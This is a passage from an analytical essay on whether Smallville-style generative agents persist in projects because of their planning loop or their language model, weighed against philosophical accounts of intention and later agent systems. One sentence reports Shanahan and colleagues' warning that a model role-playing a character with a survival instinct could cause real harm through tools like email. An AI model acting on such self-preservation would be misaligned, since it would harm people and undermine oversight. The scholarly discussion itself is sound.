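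All this happens before the game starts. During play, the program only chooses how the character meets each objective. To eat, for example, the character might stay home, go to a tavern or visit a friend's house. The program picks from the options available at that moment, using percentages that the designer sets. The designer can also let an activity start up to an hour early or late, so that days don't look identical.

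A program with no language model produces a sample character who sleeps at home until six, works at the market from seven for ten hours, eats at a tavern for two hours and goes back to bed, three days in a row. His ten hours at the market correspond to 120 five-minute steps, and his probability of staying at each step is 1, so no agent in Smallville could show better continuity.

In an earlier study, Zhao and Szafron found that people judged such characters more believable than Skyrim's own. That was a low bar, since Černý, Plch and colleagues (2015), a group of academics and game developers, complained that even successful open-world games like Skyrim had severely limited behaviour outside combat. The 2014 study compared the tool with hand-written scripts for the game Neverwinter Nights. Fifteen people used the tool, ten of them not programmers, and ten experienced programmers wrote scripts.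 The tool's users met 97 percent of the requirements on average, compared with 80 percent for the scripters. Including estimates for the characters that some scripters never finished, the scripters took about 3 hours 12 minutes and the tool's users about 1 hour 49 minutes.

In *ORACLE*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used recorded human days to supply what a designer would otherwise specify. They took sensor records from the homes of 20 people, sorted the activity into 12 types (such as sleep, work, cooking and outings) and divided each day into 288 slots of five minutes, the length of the shortest actions in Smallville. They then trained a fairly small neural network from scratch on these days.

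During training, one half of the network compresses a real day into a list of numbers, and the other half learns to rebuild the day from that list. To create a new day, the program draws the numbers at random, and the network fills the 288 slots in order, basing each on those already filled. A developer can fix some slots in advance, say an outing at ten, and have the network fill in the rest to fit. Additional training pushes the network away from days that look almost right but break a rule. The rules require, for example, one sleep of 5 to 12 hours and at least one meal.

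On the apartment records, 84 percent of the days the network wrote from scratch satisfied all the rules, compared with 47 percent for an older kind of generator. Part of that lead is to be expected, because Hong and colleagues used the same rules in the network's extra training and in scoring. Without the extra training, the figure was 59 percent. Generated days differed from the closest real day in the training data in about 100 of the 288 slots on average, so the network was not just copying.

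Neither system gives a character anything to finish. The man at the market works for ten hours without building a stall or completing any other project. ORACLE uses the single label "work" for anything from a report to a symphony, and Hong and colleagues concede that their method can't produce activities specific to one person. The two systems support the claim that a stored schedule is enough for long, lifelike stretches of the same activity, but not that it is enough for a project.

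ORACLE also gives a little support to the case for the model. Its network has learned how long people usually continue an activity, and it continues from its own earlier output without a written outline or a reaction check. (The numbers drawn at the start do feed into every slot, so they may serve as a kind of compressed outline.) A language model's training data contains far more about how people spend their afternoons than 20 households can supply. If a small network can learn from sensor records to keep working until it is time to cook, a large one may not need a planning loop to do the same.

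### No music in the code

The planning loop that Park and colleagues describe is the same for a pharmacist, a cafe owner and a sociology student, and nothing in it is specific to music. Without the model, the loop would have time slots but no activities to put in them. In the 2014 scheduler, a human designer had to supply the objectives and the options for meeting them.

The argument from defaults is weaker than it might seem because the model also answers the reaction check. With the same loop, Eddy would make no progress on his music if the model answered yes to every observation, and would keep working through a house fire if it always answered no. An agent is useful or believable only if the model can tell a father's greeting from a fire. Asked in an interview what he would do if he saw a fire in the street, Klaus said he would find out where it started and alert the fire department.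 The loop provides the check and makes staying the default, but the model sets the rate, 0.01 in the worked example, that determines how often the agent stays.

The boldest version of this case uses no plan at all. Suppose the program includes in each prompt a record of what Eddy has been doing since lunch, and a good model then has a 0.999 chance of staying with the composition at each step. Eddy would keep at it all afternoon 95 percent of the time. A plan that cut his chance of leaving at each step to a tenth would raise that to 99.5 percent, a gain of about four percentage points, compared with 61 in the earlier example. On these numbers, most of the loop's contribution disappears as the model gets better.

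Experiments with small models suggest that a record of earlier actions keeps an agent on its course. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act step by step in mazes, web shops and similar environments while their earlier responses accumulate in the prompt. It examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Words in a new response drew heavily on words near the same position in earlier responses, as one would expect if the model were using its old answers as a template. As the history grew, the model gave more weight to its own responses and less to its standing instructions.

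Wan and colleagues call this inertia and regard it as a fault. Across eight environments, the model Qwen3-8B scored 54 on average when the prompt contained its full history, and 65 when it contained only the last six rounds. It did best, at 69, when the program let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one. The gap was much wider in the maze, where the model scored 39 with the full history and 83 with the regular cuts. GPT-4o-mini, however, did better at simulated household tasks with its full history than with the last six rounds (62 against 53), presumably because it needed to know what it had already tried.

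Inertia would help Eddy while the piece was going well, because after two hours of entries about composing, another is the natural continuation. But imitation keeps an agent doing whatever it was already doing, whether or not that is worthwhile. If his keyboard broke, a model that copies the pattern of its earlier answers would have him keep playing, just as a rigid schedule would.

Inertia also complicates the example of Klaus, who ate lunch three times. A note in the prompt that he ate at noon might lead the model to treat lunch as over, but it might equally give the model a pattern to continue, so that Klaus eats a fourth lunch. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and on how the program words the note.

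Another problem with the prediction that the loop will stop mattering is that people will try longer projects with better models. If Eddy has a 0.999 chance of staying with his composition at each step and no plan, he gets through ten afternoons in a row only 62 percent of the time. With a plan that cuts his chance of leaving to a tenth, he would manage it 95 percent of the time, so the loop seems to matter again. But the model writes a new plan each morning. If each of the nine later plans has a 0.9 chance of including the composition, the chance that all nine include it is 39 percent, and the chance of ten unbroken afternoons drops to 37 percent, lower than without any plan. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the 62 percent ignores the fact that an Eddy without plans also has to pick up the piece again each day. Still, for a project that takes two weeks, returning to the work each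 day may matter more than staying with it through the afternoon, and a plan that covers only one day doesn't help Eddy return to it the next.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who chose the project, who filled in the steps, and what kept the agent working on it.

The argument from authorship goes too far when applied to the choice of project, because Eddy's description already names the composition when the model drafts his day. Eddy composes while Klaus writes about gentrification, but both run on the same code and the same model, so neither the loop nor the model alone can explain the difference. The two agents differ in their text: the paragraph the researchers wrote for each of them, and the memories each has accumulated since.

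A user can also supply a project during a run. In one demonstration, a user acted as John's "inner voice" and told him that he was going to run against Sam in the local election. John decided to run and told his wife and son. It is less clear where the project of another resident, Latoya, came from. She told Sam in the park that she was taking photographs for a project, and when he later asked about it, she said it was going well. If her starting paragraph did not mention photography, the model invented the project, but Park and colleagues do not print that paragraph.

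This limits the case for the model, because a model can stick very steadily to whatever its prompt names without adopting a project of its own. The case for the loop is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the program choosing anything.

The steps are easier to attribute, because in Smallville the model fills them in. But writing a plan is separable from being bound by it, so the model isn't necessarily holding itself to its plan just because the program hands its own text back to it. If the researchers replaced Eddy's outline with one from a crowdworker or from the 2014 scheduler, the program would look up the entry for 2:00 in exactly the same way, and Eddy would be composing. The author of the plan could still matter at the reaction check, if the replacement suited Eddy so badly that the model took every chance to depart from it. Conversely, if the program had the model write an excellent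 outline at midnight and then deleted it, that outline would have no influence at 2:00.

The case for the loop is strongest on the remaining question, which is what kept Eddy at his composition. The objection is that someone had to set the loop's default. Park and colleagues decided that an agent carries on unless it has a reason to react. They could have built a loop in which every entry lapses after five minutes unless the model renews it. With the same model and the same outline, Eddy would then have had to choose the composition again 48 times. So a person who credits the loop is, in a sense, crediting its programmers, just as the man at the market owes his ten-hour shift to a game designer.

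This seems right, but it is no reason to credit the model instead. A lock keeps a door shut even though a locksmith fitted it. The Eddy who has a history and no plan also needs a scaffold, because the model retains nothing between calls and some program has to keep the record and put it into each prompt. The choice is therefore between two scaffolds, one that supplies a plan and one that supplies a record of the past. Evidence that agents do well without a planner would not show that they do well without a scaffold.

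The systems give quite different answers to the three questions.

| System | Who or what chose the activity? | Who or what filled in the steps? | What keeps the character at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic scheduler | The game designer | The program, from the designer's options | A schedule fixed before play |
| ORACLE | A random draw, plus any slots the developer fixes | A network trained on household records | A schedule fixed in advance |
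| Smallville | Mostly the text about the agent | The language model | The stored entry, unless the model reacts to an event |
| Model with its own history, no plan | The text in the prompt | The language model | The model's tendency to continue the record |

An experiment on what keeps an agent working on a project would have to hold the project and the steps constant. One could give two copies of Eddy the same description, outline and record of the afternoon so far. For the first copy, the program would follow the outline by default, unless the model found a reason to react. For the second, it would put the outline in the prompt and let the model choose the next action. If both copies composed for equally long over many runs, the text of the plan would account for their persistence, and the default would add little. If the second copy drifted despite having the plan in its prompt, the default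 would account for most of the first copy's persistence. Breaking the keyboard at 2:00 in both versions would then show whether either copy could adapt its plan.

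## Whether the whole system intends anything or only follows a schedule

Neither the language model nor the planning loop alone could keep Eddy working on his composition, so it may be a mistake to divide the credit between them. Perhaps the model, the memory stream and the stored plan together intend to write the piece, much as a person can intend something without any single part of the brain intending it. The opposite view is that the system intends nothing, and that the viewer attributes a purpose to a character who is only following a timetable.

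Choosing between these views requires an account of what an intention is. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account suits this case well because he described intentions by their function and then helped turn that description into a design for a computer program.

### What an intention does

In Bratman's planning theory (*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, 1987), a desire is only one influence on what a person does. Someone can want both to see a film tonight and to finish a tax return. Once she intends to see the film, she has settled what to do with the evening and turns to which cinema to go to and which bus to take.

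Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explained why a machine would need something similar. An ideal agent could compare all its possible actions at every moment, but a real one needs time to think, and the facts it started from would be out of date before it finished. Most planning programs of the period were designed on the assumption that the world would not change while they worked out a plan. Bratman and colleagues proposed letting an agent's existing plans limit how much more thinking it has to do.

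Someone who plans to attend a meeting doesn't keep asking herself whether to go. She works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes other plans on the assumption that she will be there. An intention therefore settles a question, resists reconsideration, rules out incompatible options and prompts reasoning about means.

In their design, two components propose actions. One looks for ways to carry out existing plans, and the other looks for opportunities and threats in the surroundings. A compatibility filter discards proposals that clash with existing plans, and a slower process of deliberation weighs the rest. An override allows a clashing proposal to be deliberated on anyway under certain conditions.

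Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with a repair robot named Rosie, which sets out to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube. If the problem is only the contrast setting, Rosie should reconsider, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a tube. If Rosie instead finds a very slightly better tube on site, comparing the two could take more time than the improvement is worth, in which case Rosie would be right to fit the one it brought. They call an agent cautious when it reopens a plan and bold when it doesn't, and they argue that no design can avoid both reconsidering needlessly and failing to reconsider when it should.

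### Eddy's timetable and the four marks

Eddy's day plan settles what he does at 2:00. No deliberation preceded the plan, but it could still be an intention, since people also form intentions without weighing alternatives.

Once an agent has settled a question, it should also be able to base further plans on the answer, and the agents in Smallville did this with mixed results. Isabella invited customers to her party, spent the afternoon before it decorating the cafe and asked Maria to help, all of which made sense only if the party was going to happen. Tom, by contrast, was sure he had to discuss the election at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. Bratman and colleagues say an agent's plans should be achievable if its beliefs are true. Tom's plan didn't conflict with his beliefs, but it depended on something he didn't know to be true.

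The plan also resists reconsideration, though not quite as the theory requires. Bratman and colleagues want a filter that takes much less computation than deliberation and sorts proposals by whether they fit the plan. The simple filter in Smallville is the code that drops events the agent has recently registered. It sorts events by novelty, so it may drop a fire the agent has already seen but let through a passing cat it hasn't. Everything new goes to the language model, whose single answer covers both whether the event matters and what to do about it. This reaction check is closer to deliberation than to a filter, so the plan probably saves the system little computation. Park and colleagues wanted the plan for a different purpose, to make the agent's day coherent.

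Smallville does worst at ruling out incompatible options. The reaction check can detect that a reaction would clash with the plan only if a memory search happens to retrieve the plan. After a reaction, a new timetable replaces the old one. It contains no clashes because it has one entry for each time, but it overwrites the old commitment. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, the old commitment would normally have blocked the new option.

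The order of the steps causes another problem. As Park and colleagues describe it, the program rewrites the plan before it generates the conversation. If Eddy promises a friend at noon to play pool at 3:00, the program has already rewritten his plan without that promise. The promise enters his memory, but his timetable may still have him composing at 3:00. This might help explain why four agents expressed interest in the Valentine's party but didn't plan to attend. Rajiv, who said he missed it because of his upcoming show, looks more like an agent whose existing plans ruled out a conflicting one. But he gave that reason in an interview afterwards, when the model only had to generate a plausible excuse.

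The fourth mark seems at first to be the best match. Bratman and colleagues recommend partial plans, because details about the distant future are often wasted. Someone can decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take and which credit card to use, provided she fills in the necessary steps in time. Smallville's outline, which the model splits up shortly before it is needed, has the same shape. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, credit generative agents with "believable, human-like, means-end reasoning capabilities". (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and BDI agents are programs built on Bratman's ideas.)

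But the loop can divide four hours into smaller pieces without working out what a composition needs. The woman who wants the book has to find steps that will get it for her. Eddy's plan only has to fill the time, and a snack and a walk do that as well as orchestration would. If the piece required a score from the library by 3:00, no part of the loop would check that he had fetched it.

The model sometimes keeps an agent pursuing a goal after a first attempt fails, even though the planning loop doesn't tell it to. In one demonstration, a user changed the state of Isabella's stove to "burning" while she was making breakfast. She turned the stove off and made breakfast again, although the loop had only prompted the model to decide whether and how she should react.

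### When an agent may drop a goal

Bratman's marks are matters of degree. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the idea of commitment exact by specifying the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out its definition, which for a single agent shortens to:

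```
Pφ  =  C(Lφ)  ∧  B(¬φ)  ∧  [ ¬C(Lφ) only after B(φ) ∨ B(□¬φ) ]
```

Here φ is a state of affairs, such as "the piece is finished", and Pφ means that the agent has φ as a persistent goal. C stands for what the agent chooses and B for what it believes. Lφ ("later φ") means that φ is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬φ means that φ will never be true. ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". In words, the agent has chosen that φ will come true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will not give up that choice until it believes either that φ is true or that it never will be.

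In the technical sense used here, an agent chooses φ when φ comes true later in every course of events it selects from those it believes possible. It therefore cannot go on choosing φ once it believes that φ will never happen, and it cannot have φ as a persistent goal once it believes φ is true. Under this definition, the agent cannot drop a persistent goal too early or keep it too long.

Eddy stops composing at 5:00 because his timetable entry ends, whether or not the piece is finished. If he writes the last bar at 3:00, the timetable still assigns him two more hours of composing, unless the model treats the finished piece as a reason to react.

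A defender of the timetable could choose a different φ. One of Klaus's plan entries specifies 180 minutes from 9 am at his desk in the dorm to "read and take notes for research paper", and mentions the paper only as the purpose of the notes. If Eddy's goal is likewise to have spent 1:00 to 5:00 on his composition, the timetable meets the definition rather well. By 5:00 he has either spent those hours composing or lost the chance to, so he may drop the goal.

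This fit is too easy to achieve, since any goal with a fixed end time expires in the same way. It also leaves out the role of beliefs, because Cohen and Levesque's agent drops a goal based on what it believes about that goal, while the Smallville program moves to the next entry when its scheduled time arrives.

Ciatto and colleagues describe a similar difference between procedural goals, which name something for the agent to do, and declarative goals, which name a state of the world to reach. They imagine an agent on a grid that has to reach home but has no plan. A good plan from a language model would contain three rules: if the agent is home, it does nothing more; if home is in a neighbouring square, it moves there; otherwise, it moves in a random free direction and tries again. The agent would search clumsily, but it would continue until it got home. A model can therefore write plans that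 include a condition for success. In Smallville, the model writes a list of activities with times because the planning prompt calls for one.

Eddy's description is a better candidate for a persistent goal than his timetable. It includes his wish to spend more time on the composition in the coming days, and that wish doesn't expire at 5:00 and can influence Thursday's plan. But no rule keeps the wish there until he finishes the composition, so it could disappear the next time the scaffold rebuilds the description.

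A wish in a description also leads to nothing unless the agent acts on it, and the original definition has trouble capturing this. Creel and colleagues report an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Suppose that no agent keeps a goal forever, so Eddy must eventually drop his goal of finishing the piece. Under the definition, he can drop it only after he believes that the piece is finished or never will be. If he never comes to believe that it never will be, he must come to believe that it is finished, and if his beliefs about such things are always correct, it is finished. The argument therefore proves that the piece gets finished without requiring Eddy to write a single note.

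Creel and colleagues block this result by assuming that agents don't put things off forever. With that assumption, a committed agent must eventually form an intention in the stronger sense, believing that it is now carrying out a plan that will achieve the goal. This somewhat supports the view that Smallville's parts work together. The description can carry a commitment that outlasts the day, and the day plan gets the agent to act on it.

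Creel and colleagues' second repair is less favourable to Smallville. Singh pointed out that under the original definitions an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row, because it can't have the goal of having done what it has just done. Creel and colleagues answer that agents intend actions for the sake of outcomes, so a lumberjack who swings twice intends a deeper cut the second time. On his second afternoon of composing, Eddy should likewise aim at whatever he left unfinished on the first, but the system as Park and colleagues describe it has no place to record how far the piece has got.

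### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

These definitions assume that the agent has beliefs and makes choices. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those in Smallville plausibly have beliefs and desires. They call such systems language agents, meaning programs that surround a language model with memory and planning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply existing theories of mind to language agents. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner representation that has the believed content and plays the right causal role. The scaffold takes a sentence from Eddy's memory, that his father is interested in his school work, and puts it into a prompt, where it affects how Eddy answers his father. On this view the sentence works as a belief, and a sentence about what Eddy wants to do, which affects his plans, works as a desire. Dispositionalists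 look at how a system tends to act and reason, and interpretationists ask whether its behaviour makes sense as the rational result of certain beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents do well by these standards too.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then argue that if a life goes well to the extent that desires are satisfied, and a language agent has desires, its life can go well or badly. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty matters morally. Only their claim about beliefs and desires bears on whether Eddy can intend to finish his piece, and it needs fewer premises than their conclusion about wellbeing.

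The philosopher Patrick Butlin replied in 2024 that many language agents are agents, but that a desire has to do much more than represent a goal. His reply has some force in Eddy's case. A person who wants to finish a piece is usually pleased by progress, frustrated by delay and ready to give up other things for it. Eddy is described as excited, and the model can write excited dialogue from that description, but Park and colleagues describe no mechanism that weighs the composition against his other wants or strengthens his wish to finish it after a good afternoon.

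As a counterexample to the claim that an agent's architecture enforces these roles, an online critic imagined a program that stores the opposite of every task it receives and reverses it again on retrieval. The program would behave normally, even though its memory would be full of tasks it was never going to do. A defender of the claim can answer that a stored sentence gets its meaning from its effects, so in this program "don't compose" means "compose". That seems right, but it implies that the words in an agent's memory show what the agent intends only if the surrounding code uses them in the ordinary way.

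Even if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, Eddy may not intend anything. Bratman's central claim is that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. A person can want to compose and believe that this afternoon is a good time for it without having decided to compose then. Eddy's stored sentences could give him beliefs and desires even if his timetable didn't rule out a game of pool.

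### Disney characters and stage parts

Park and colleagues would reject this line of thought. They deny that their agents have genuine agency in a footnote to the conference version of their paper, published in autumn 2023. Their comparison of the agents with Disney characters comes from older research on believable agents, which aimed to create an illusion of life through characters that appeared to make decisions and act of their own volition.

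The footnote comparing the agents to Disney characters is a disclaimer that Park and colleagues don't argue for, and what they set out to build doesn't settle what they built. The comparison fits what a viewer sees better than how the program works. An animator draws every frame in which a Disney character reacts to a fire, but nobody scripted Isabella turning off the stove. The researchers also credit the agent architecture with starting the invitations, the decorating and the dates that led up to the party.

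Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023). When a model trained to continue text is given a description of a character, it continues the text as that character would. They recommend using words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character, but not applying them literally to the model. On this account, the sentence about Eddy's wish for more hours is like a note to an actor, and the model plays an industrious student because the prompt describes one.

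Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compare a language model to a performer who keeps many possible characters in play, with each new word narrowing the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing fairly thinks of an object and sticks with it, but a language model needn't settle on an object at all. When the player gives up and asks for the answer, the model names something that fits its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that answer, the model may name something else that fits equally well.

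The same account applies to Eddy at midnight. Before the model completes the list that breaks off at "1)", the prompt is compatible with many different plans for Wednesday. The model produces one of them, and the program stores it. In twenty questions, this would be like writing the object on a slip of paper before the first question. The game would then have a definite answer, even though the model itself still retains nothing between turns. The role-play account is therefore a good reason to deny that the language model intends to compose, but it doesn't show that the whole system, including the stored plan, has no commitment.

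Role play can still have real effects. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a model playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real harm if it had access to tools such as email. Similarly, an agent that played a persistent composer well enough would finish a piece if the piano and the score were real parts of the town's program.

### Plans as programs and plans as directions

Agre and Chapman argued in *What are plans for?* (MIT memo, 1988; published 1990) that people hardly ever follow plans mechanically. Anyone who says that Eddy merely follows a schedule assumes that following a plan is mechanical.

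Agre and Chapman contrast two views of plans. In the first, a plan is like a computer program that a clever planner writes and a simple device carries out step by step, without judgment. If something goes wrong, the device stops and returns control to the planner. Agre and Chapman object that such plans are too hard to compute, that other agents' actions disrupt them, and that a simple device needs every detail spelled out. The device would also have to recognise which things in front of it the plan refers to, which often takes knowledge it doesn't have.

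On the second view, a plan is like directions from a friend. Agre wrote a one-sentence route from his Boston flat to the subway station about three blocks away, and three people who didn't know the area followed it without difficulty. The directions included crossing Essex Street, which had no sign near that corner, and left out a detour around a fence, but the three could see what was meant once they got there. Arcade players whom Agre and Chapman filmed treated instructions the same way. A player who heard "Turn left!" might first turn right to shoot a monster, and neither player regarded this as disobedience. Someone using such a plan continually decides what to do, and the plan is one resource among several for doing so.

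Agre and Chapman also wrote a program, Pengi, that works without plans. It plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. To hit a bee that isn't lined up with any cube, the penguin may have to kick a cube into position, walk round it and kick it again. A conventional program would make the last kick because it had reached that step of its plan, while Pengi makes it because it detects a cube lined up with a bee. An observer might see the same actions in both cases.

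By this standard, a plan in Smallville works partly as a program and partly as directions. The software switches Eddy to his composition at 1:00 because the clock has reached that entry, just as the conventional program kicks because it has reached step four. But the entry, "Work on his new music composition," leaves almost everything about the activity open, and the model fills it in using its knowledge of musicians. The model also turned a walk around his workspace into a walk in the garden, a sensible liberty like those Agre's pedestrians took.

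Agre and Chapman also challenge the first answer. Bratman and colleagues want plans to spare an agent from constantly reconsidering what to do, whereas Agre and Chapman think sensible action depends on doing exactly that. If they are right, an agent could pursue a project for weeks without anything that passes Bratman's four tests, because each look at the unfinished musical score would give it a reason to continue. Eddy can't do this in Smallville because he has no score to look at.

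### Where the two answers part

On an undisturbed afternoon, Eddy would do the same things whether he intended to finish the piece or was only following a schedule. The difference would show when keeping to the schedule no longer helped him finish the piece. The examples below are invented.

| What happens | If the system intends to finish the piece | If it only enacts a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy writes the last bar at 3:00 | He stops composing | He composes until 5:00 |
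| A visitor takes up two hours of the afternoon | He makes up the time in the evening | He has dinner at 5:30, and the two hours are lost |
| His teacher cancels the assignment, but his timetable stays the same | He drops the piece, unless he has another reason to write it | He composes until 5:00 |
| He hears at noon that someone will lock the music room at 3:00 | He starts earlier or finds another piano | He arrives at a locked door |

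A single sensible response would not settle whether the system intends anything, because the schedule comes with a reaction check. If Eddy finds the door locked, the model may well send him to another piano, since the obstacle is right in front of him. The warning at noon is a better test because it matters only for what he means to do three hours later, so the system has to connect a present event with a later part of its own plan. A system that only follows a schedule and uses a good model to react to events should handle immediate problems well and problems that are still hours away badly, while an agent with an intention should cope with both.

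One could also test the role-play account by keeping Eddy's project and timetable the same but describing him as someone who never finishes anything. If the model is playing a part, this Eddy should abandon the piece at the first excuse, or with none. Temperament affects people's persistence too, so the result would need careful interpretation. But if that description made more difference than a broken keyboard or an approaching deadline, it would be hard to argue that the system was committed to the piece.

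Park and colleagues ran none of these tests, though their examples contain hints of both intention and schedule-following. Isabella's second breakfast suggests a goal that persisted after the first way of reaching it failed. Eddy's brainstorming at 1:00, for a piece he had already been working on, suggests a timetable that didn't take the project into account. They present both examples as illustrations and do not report how often the agents behaved in either way.

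## What changes when the planner is removed or redesigned

The most direct test of the planning loop would be to remove it and see whether the agents still keep to their projects. In their 2023 ablation, Park and colleagues removed the plans only for interviews, after the agents had already lived through the simulation with planning in place. The researchers concluded that observation, planning and reflection each contribute critically to believable behaviour, but the result is only indirect evidence about persistence.

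### Five answers to every question

The researchers ran the full system for two game days and then asked the agents 25 interview questions, five for each of five abilities: describing oneself, remembering, planning, reacting and reflecting. For example, they asked what an agent would be doing at 10 am the next day, or what it would do if its breakfast were burning.

Park and colleagues collected five versions of each agent's answers. In the full version, the model could draw on the observations, plans and reflections in the agent's memory stream. The researchers then removed the reflections, then the plans as well, and finally the observations, leaving the model nothing from the stream. For the fifth version, a crowdworker watched a replay of the agent's two days, inspected its memory stream and wrote the answers in its voice. The researchers used these human answers as a check of basic competence,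 not of the best a person could do.

One hundred evaluators then compared the versions. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent, read the answers to one question per ability, and ranked the five versions from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which extends the Elo chess rating system to games with more than two players. A version's rating rises when it ranks above others, and rises more when those others have high ratings. Two versions with the same rating should each rank above the other about half the time.

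| Who or what answered | Rating | Gain from the added records |
|---|---|---|
| Model with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 | 3.01 (reflections) |
| Model with observations and plans | 26.88 | 1.24 (plans) |
| Model with observations only | 25.64 | 4.43 (observations) |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | |
| Model with none of these records | 21.21 | |

The full version scores 8.68 points higher than the version with no records. Observations account for 51 percent of that difference, reflections for 35 percent and plans for 14 percent.

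TrueSkill's formula converts a difference in points into a chance of winning a comparison. Park and colleagues do not state their settings, so the figures here assume the standard ones, which fit their ratings' average of about 25. A gain of 1.24 points means that answers with plans would win about 58 percent of comparisons with answers without them. The corresponding figures are 69 percent for adding reflections and 77 percent for adding observations.

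The gain from plans is modest but probably not due to chance. In a test on the raw rankings, every pair of versions differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers and the model with no records. Park and colleagues also report that the full version beat the version with no records by eight standard deviations. A TrueSkill standard deviation measures uncertainty about the rating and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so this figure is a poor guide to how much better the answers were. On TrueSkill's standard settings, the full version would win about 93 percent of comparisons against the version with no records.

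### What the interviews left in place

All the versions of Eddy drew on the same two days, which he had lived with the planner running. If the researchers had asked the version without plans how he spent Wednesday afternoon, the model could still have read in his observations that he was composing at 2:00, 2:15 and 2:30. He was composing then because he was following his day plan.

Park and colleagues call their estimates conservative, since an agent without a planner would have taken a different path through the two days. They did not rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. That choice is sensible for judging interview answers, which need a shared past, but a study of persistence would measure that divergence.

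The interviews also bypassed the loop's default of carrying on with the plan, which is the main reason to credit the loop with an agent's persistence. The released code seems to keep the plan both as a memory and as a schedule that the program looks up by the time of day, and the ablation withheld only the memory. To answer an interview question, the program does not need to look up the current schedule entry or check whether the agent should react to an event in the town.

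Observations, reflections and plans can be present or absent in eight combinations. The researchers tested four, none of which removed only the plans. Because they removed reflections before plans, the 1.24-point difference measures what plans add for an agent that has observations but no reflections. Plans might add less in the full design, where a reflection about Klaus's dedication to his research already points him towards the library. They might add more if a model uses a plan better when it has a general idea of what the agent cares about. Testing a version with observations and reflections but no plans would have helped to settle this, and would have needed only one more set of answers.

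Each evaluator gave one believability ranking based on five answers, only one of which was to a question about plans. This procedure would not detect an agent that described tomorrow's schedule convincingly and then abandoned it.

Running the town many times with and without the planner would avoid most of these problems, because chance differences between runs average out. Several developers of later systems reran their simulations after changing how the agents plan, but none of the experiments described here removed only Smallville's day planner.

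### Holding on to an activity

A program can keep an agent at an activity without giving it an outline of the day. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) describes characters in a 3D world who interact with each other and with people in real time, and who cost 30 to 100 times less than Smallville's agents. A Lyfe agent selects an option, such as talking to someone, and keeps to it until it ends. It chooses individual actions within that option, so the program does not reconsider the activity at every step.

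Smallville's default of carrying on has a similar effect, but it applies to an entry in a day plan. In a Lyfe agent, the rule covers only the option the agent has already selected. It could keep Eddy at the keyboard until a composing session ended, but it alone would not bring him back to the piece the next day.

*Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) saves money in another way, by reusing plans. The model breaks an activity down into smaller steps, and the program stores them with the conditions under which they apply. When the agent later faces an activity with a similar description and the surroundings meet those conditions, the program retrieves the old plan instead of calling the model again. The developers had to set the similarity threshold high enough to keep agents from carrying out plans that don't fit the occasion, but low enough to keep the store from filling up with near-duplicates.

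Under this design, an agent could keep a steady routine for weeks with very little input from the model after the first few days. Reusing steps works well for breakfast but poorly for a composition. If Thursday's description is again "work on his new music composition", the program may retrieve Wednesday's steps and have Eddy brainstorm the piece again. Reuse would help a project only if each day's description recorded how far he had got.

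### Duties first, leisure later

In Smallville, the morning outline lists a class, a walk and a composition in the same way, as entries with times. Bougie and Watanabe (2025) separate such activities by priority in *CitySim*. They simulated 1,000 agents in Tokyo, each with a home, a job or school, habits, needs and beliefs about the places it visits.

Each morning, the planner starts with an empty day and enters fixed duties, such as sleep and work. It then places meals, washing and errands in the gaps, splitting a gap when an activity is shorter than the time available. Any remaining time stays empty until the agent reaches it. A single call to the model then proposes three activities, estimates how well each would satisfy the agent, and picks the best.

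How well a project is protected therefore depends on whether it is the agent's job or a hobby. If composing is Eddy's job, the planner reserves time for it first. If it is his hobby, the model has to choose it over two other candidates every time he has a free hour, so he is almost in the position of an agent without a plan. A separate list of goals for the next few weeks and the longer term helps the hobby. The model revises this list once a month or after a major event such as a change of job, and the goals inform the planning. Smallville has no such list, only a description that the scaffold keeps rebuilding.

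Bougie and Watanabe removed one part of their system at a time and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how human the agents' behaviour seemed. For daily activities, the full system scored 4.37. The score fell to 3.72 without the recursive planning, to 3.80 without the long-term goals and to 3.55 without the needs, so on this measure the goals matter almost as much as the planner. Removing the goals lowered the activities score by 0.57, about twice the drop for either dialogue or travel, although Bougie and Watanabe write that those two suffered most noticeably.

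A comparison with Smallville's design puts the planner's contribution in perspective. The same judge gave that design 3.11 for daily activities, although it has a day planner. CitySim without its recursive planning still scored 0.61 points higher, so other parts must account for much of its lead. (*Affordable Generative Agents* scored 3.22, so reusing plans did not make the agents' days look less human to this judge.)

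Bougie and Watanabe do not describe what replaced the missing step, so it isn't clear how much planning was left in the reduced system. They also concede that the number of interacting modules makes it hard to isolate each one's effect, and that GPT-4o may be biased towards agents that run on the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Removing needs caused the largest drop in score, which is the most awkward result for the question of persistence. Bougie and Watanabe attribute the drop to rigidity, since agents without a sense of hunger or fatigue no longer interrupted or reordered their plans. The part whose removal lowered the score most is therefore one that makes agents leave what they are doing. A system can score higher for humanlike behaviour by giving up an activity at a plausible moment, whether or not the agent ever returns to it.

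### How often to reopen the plan

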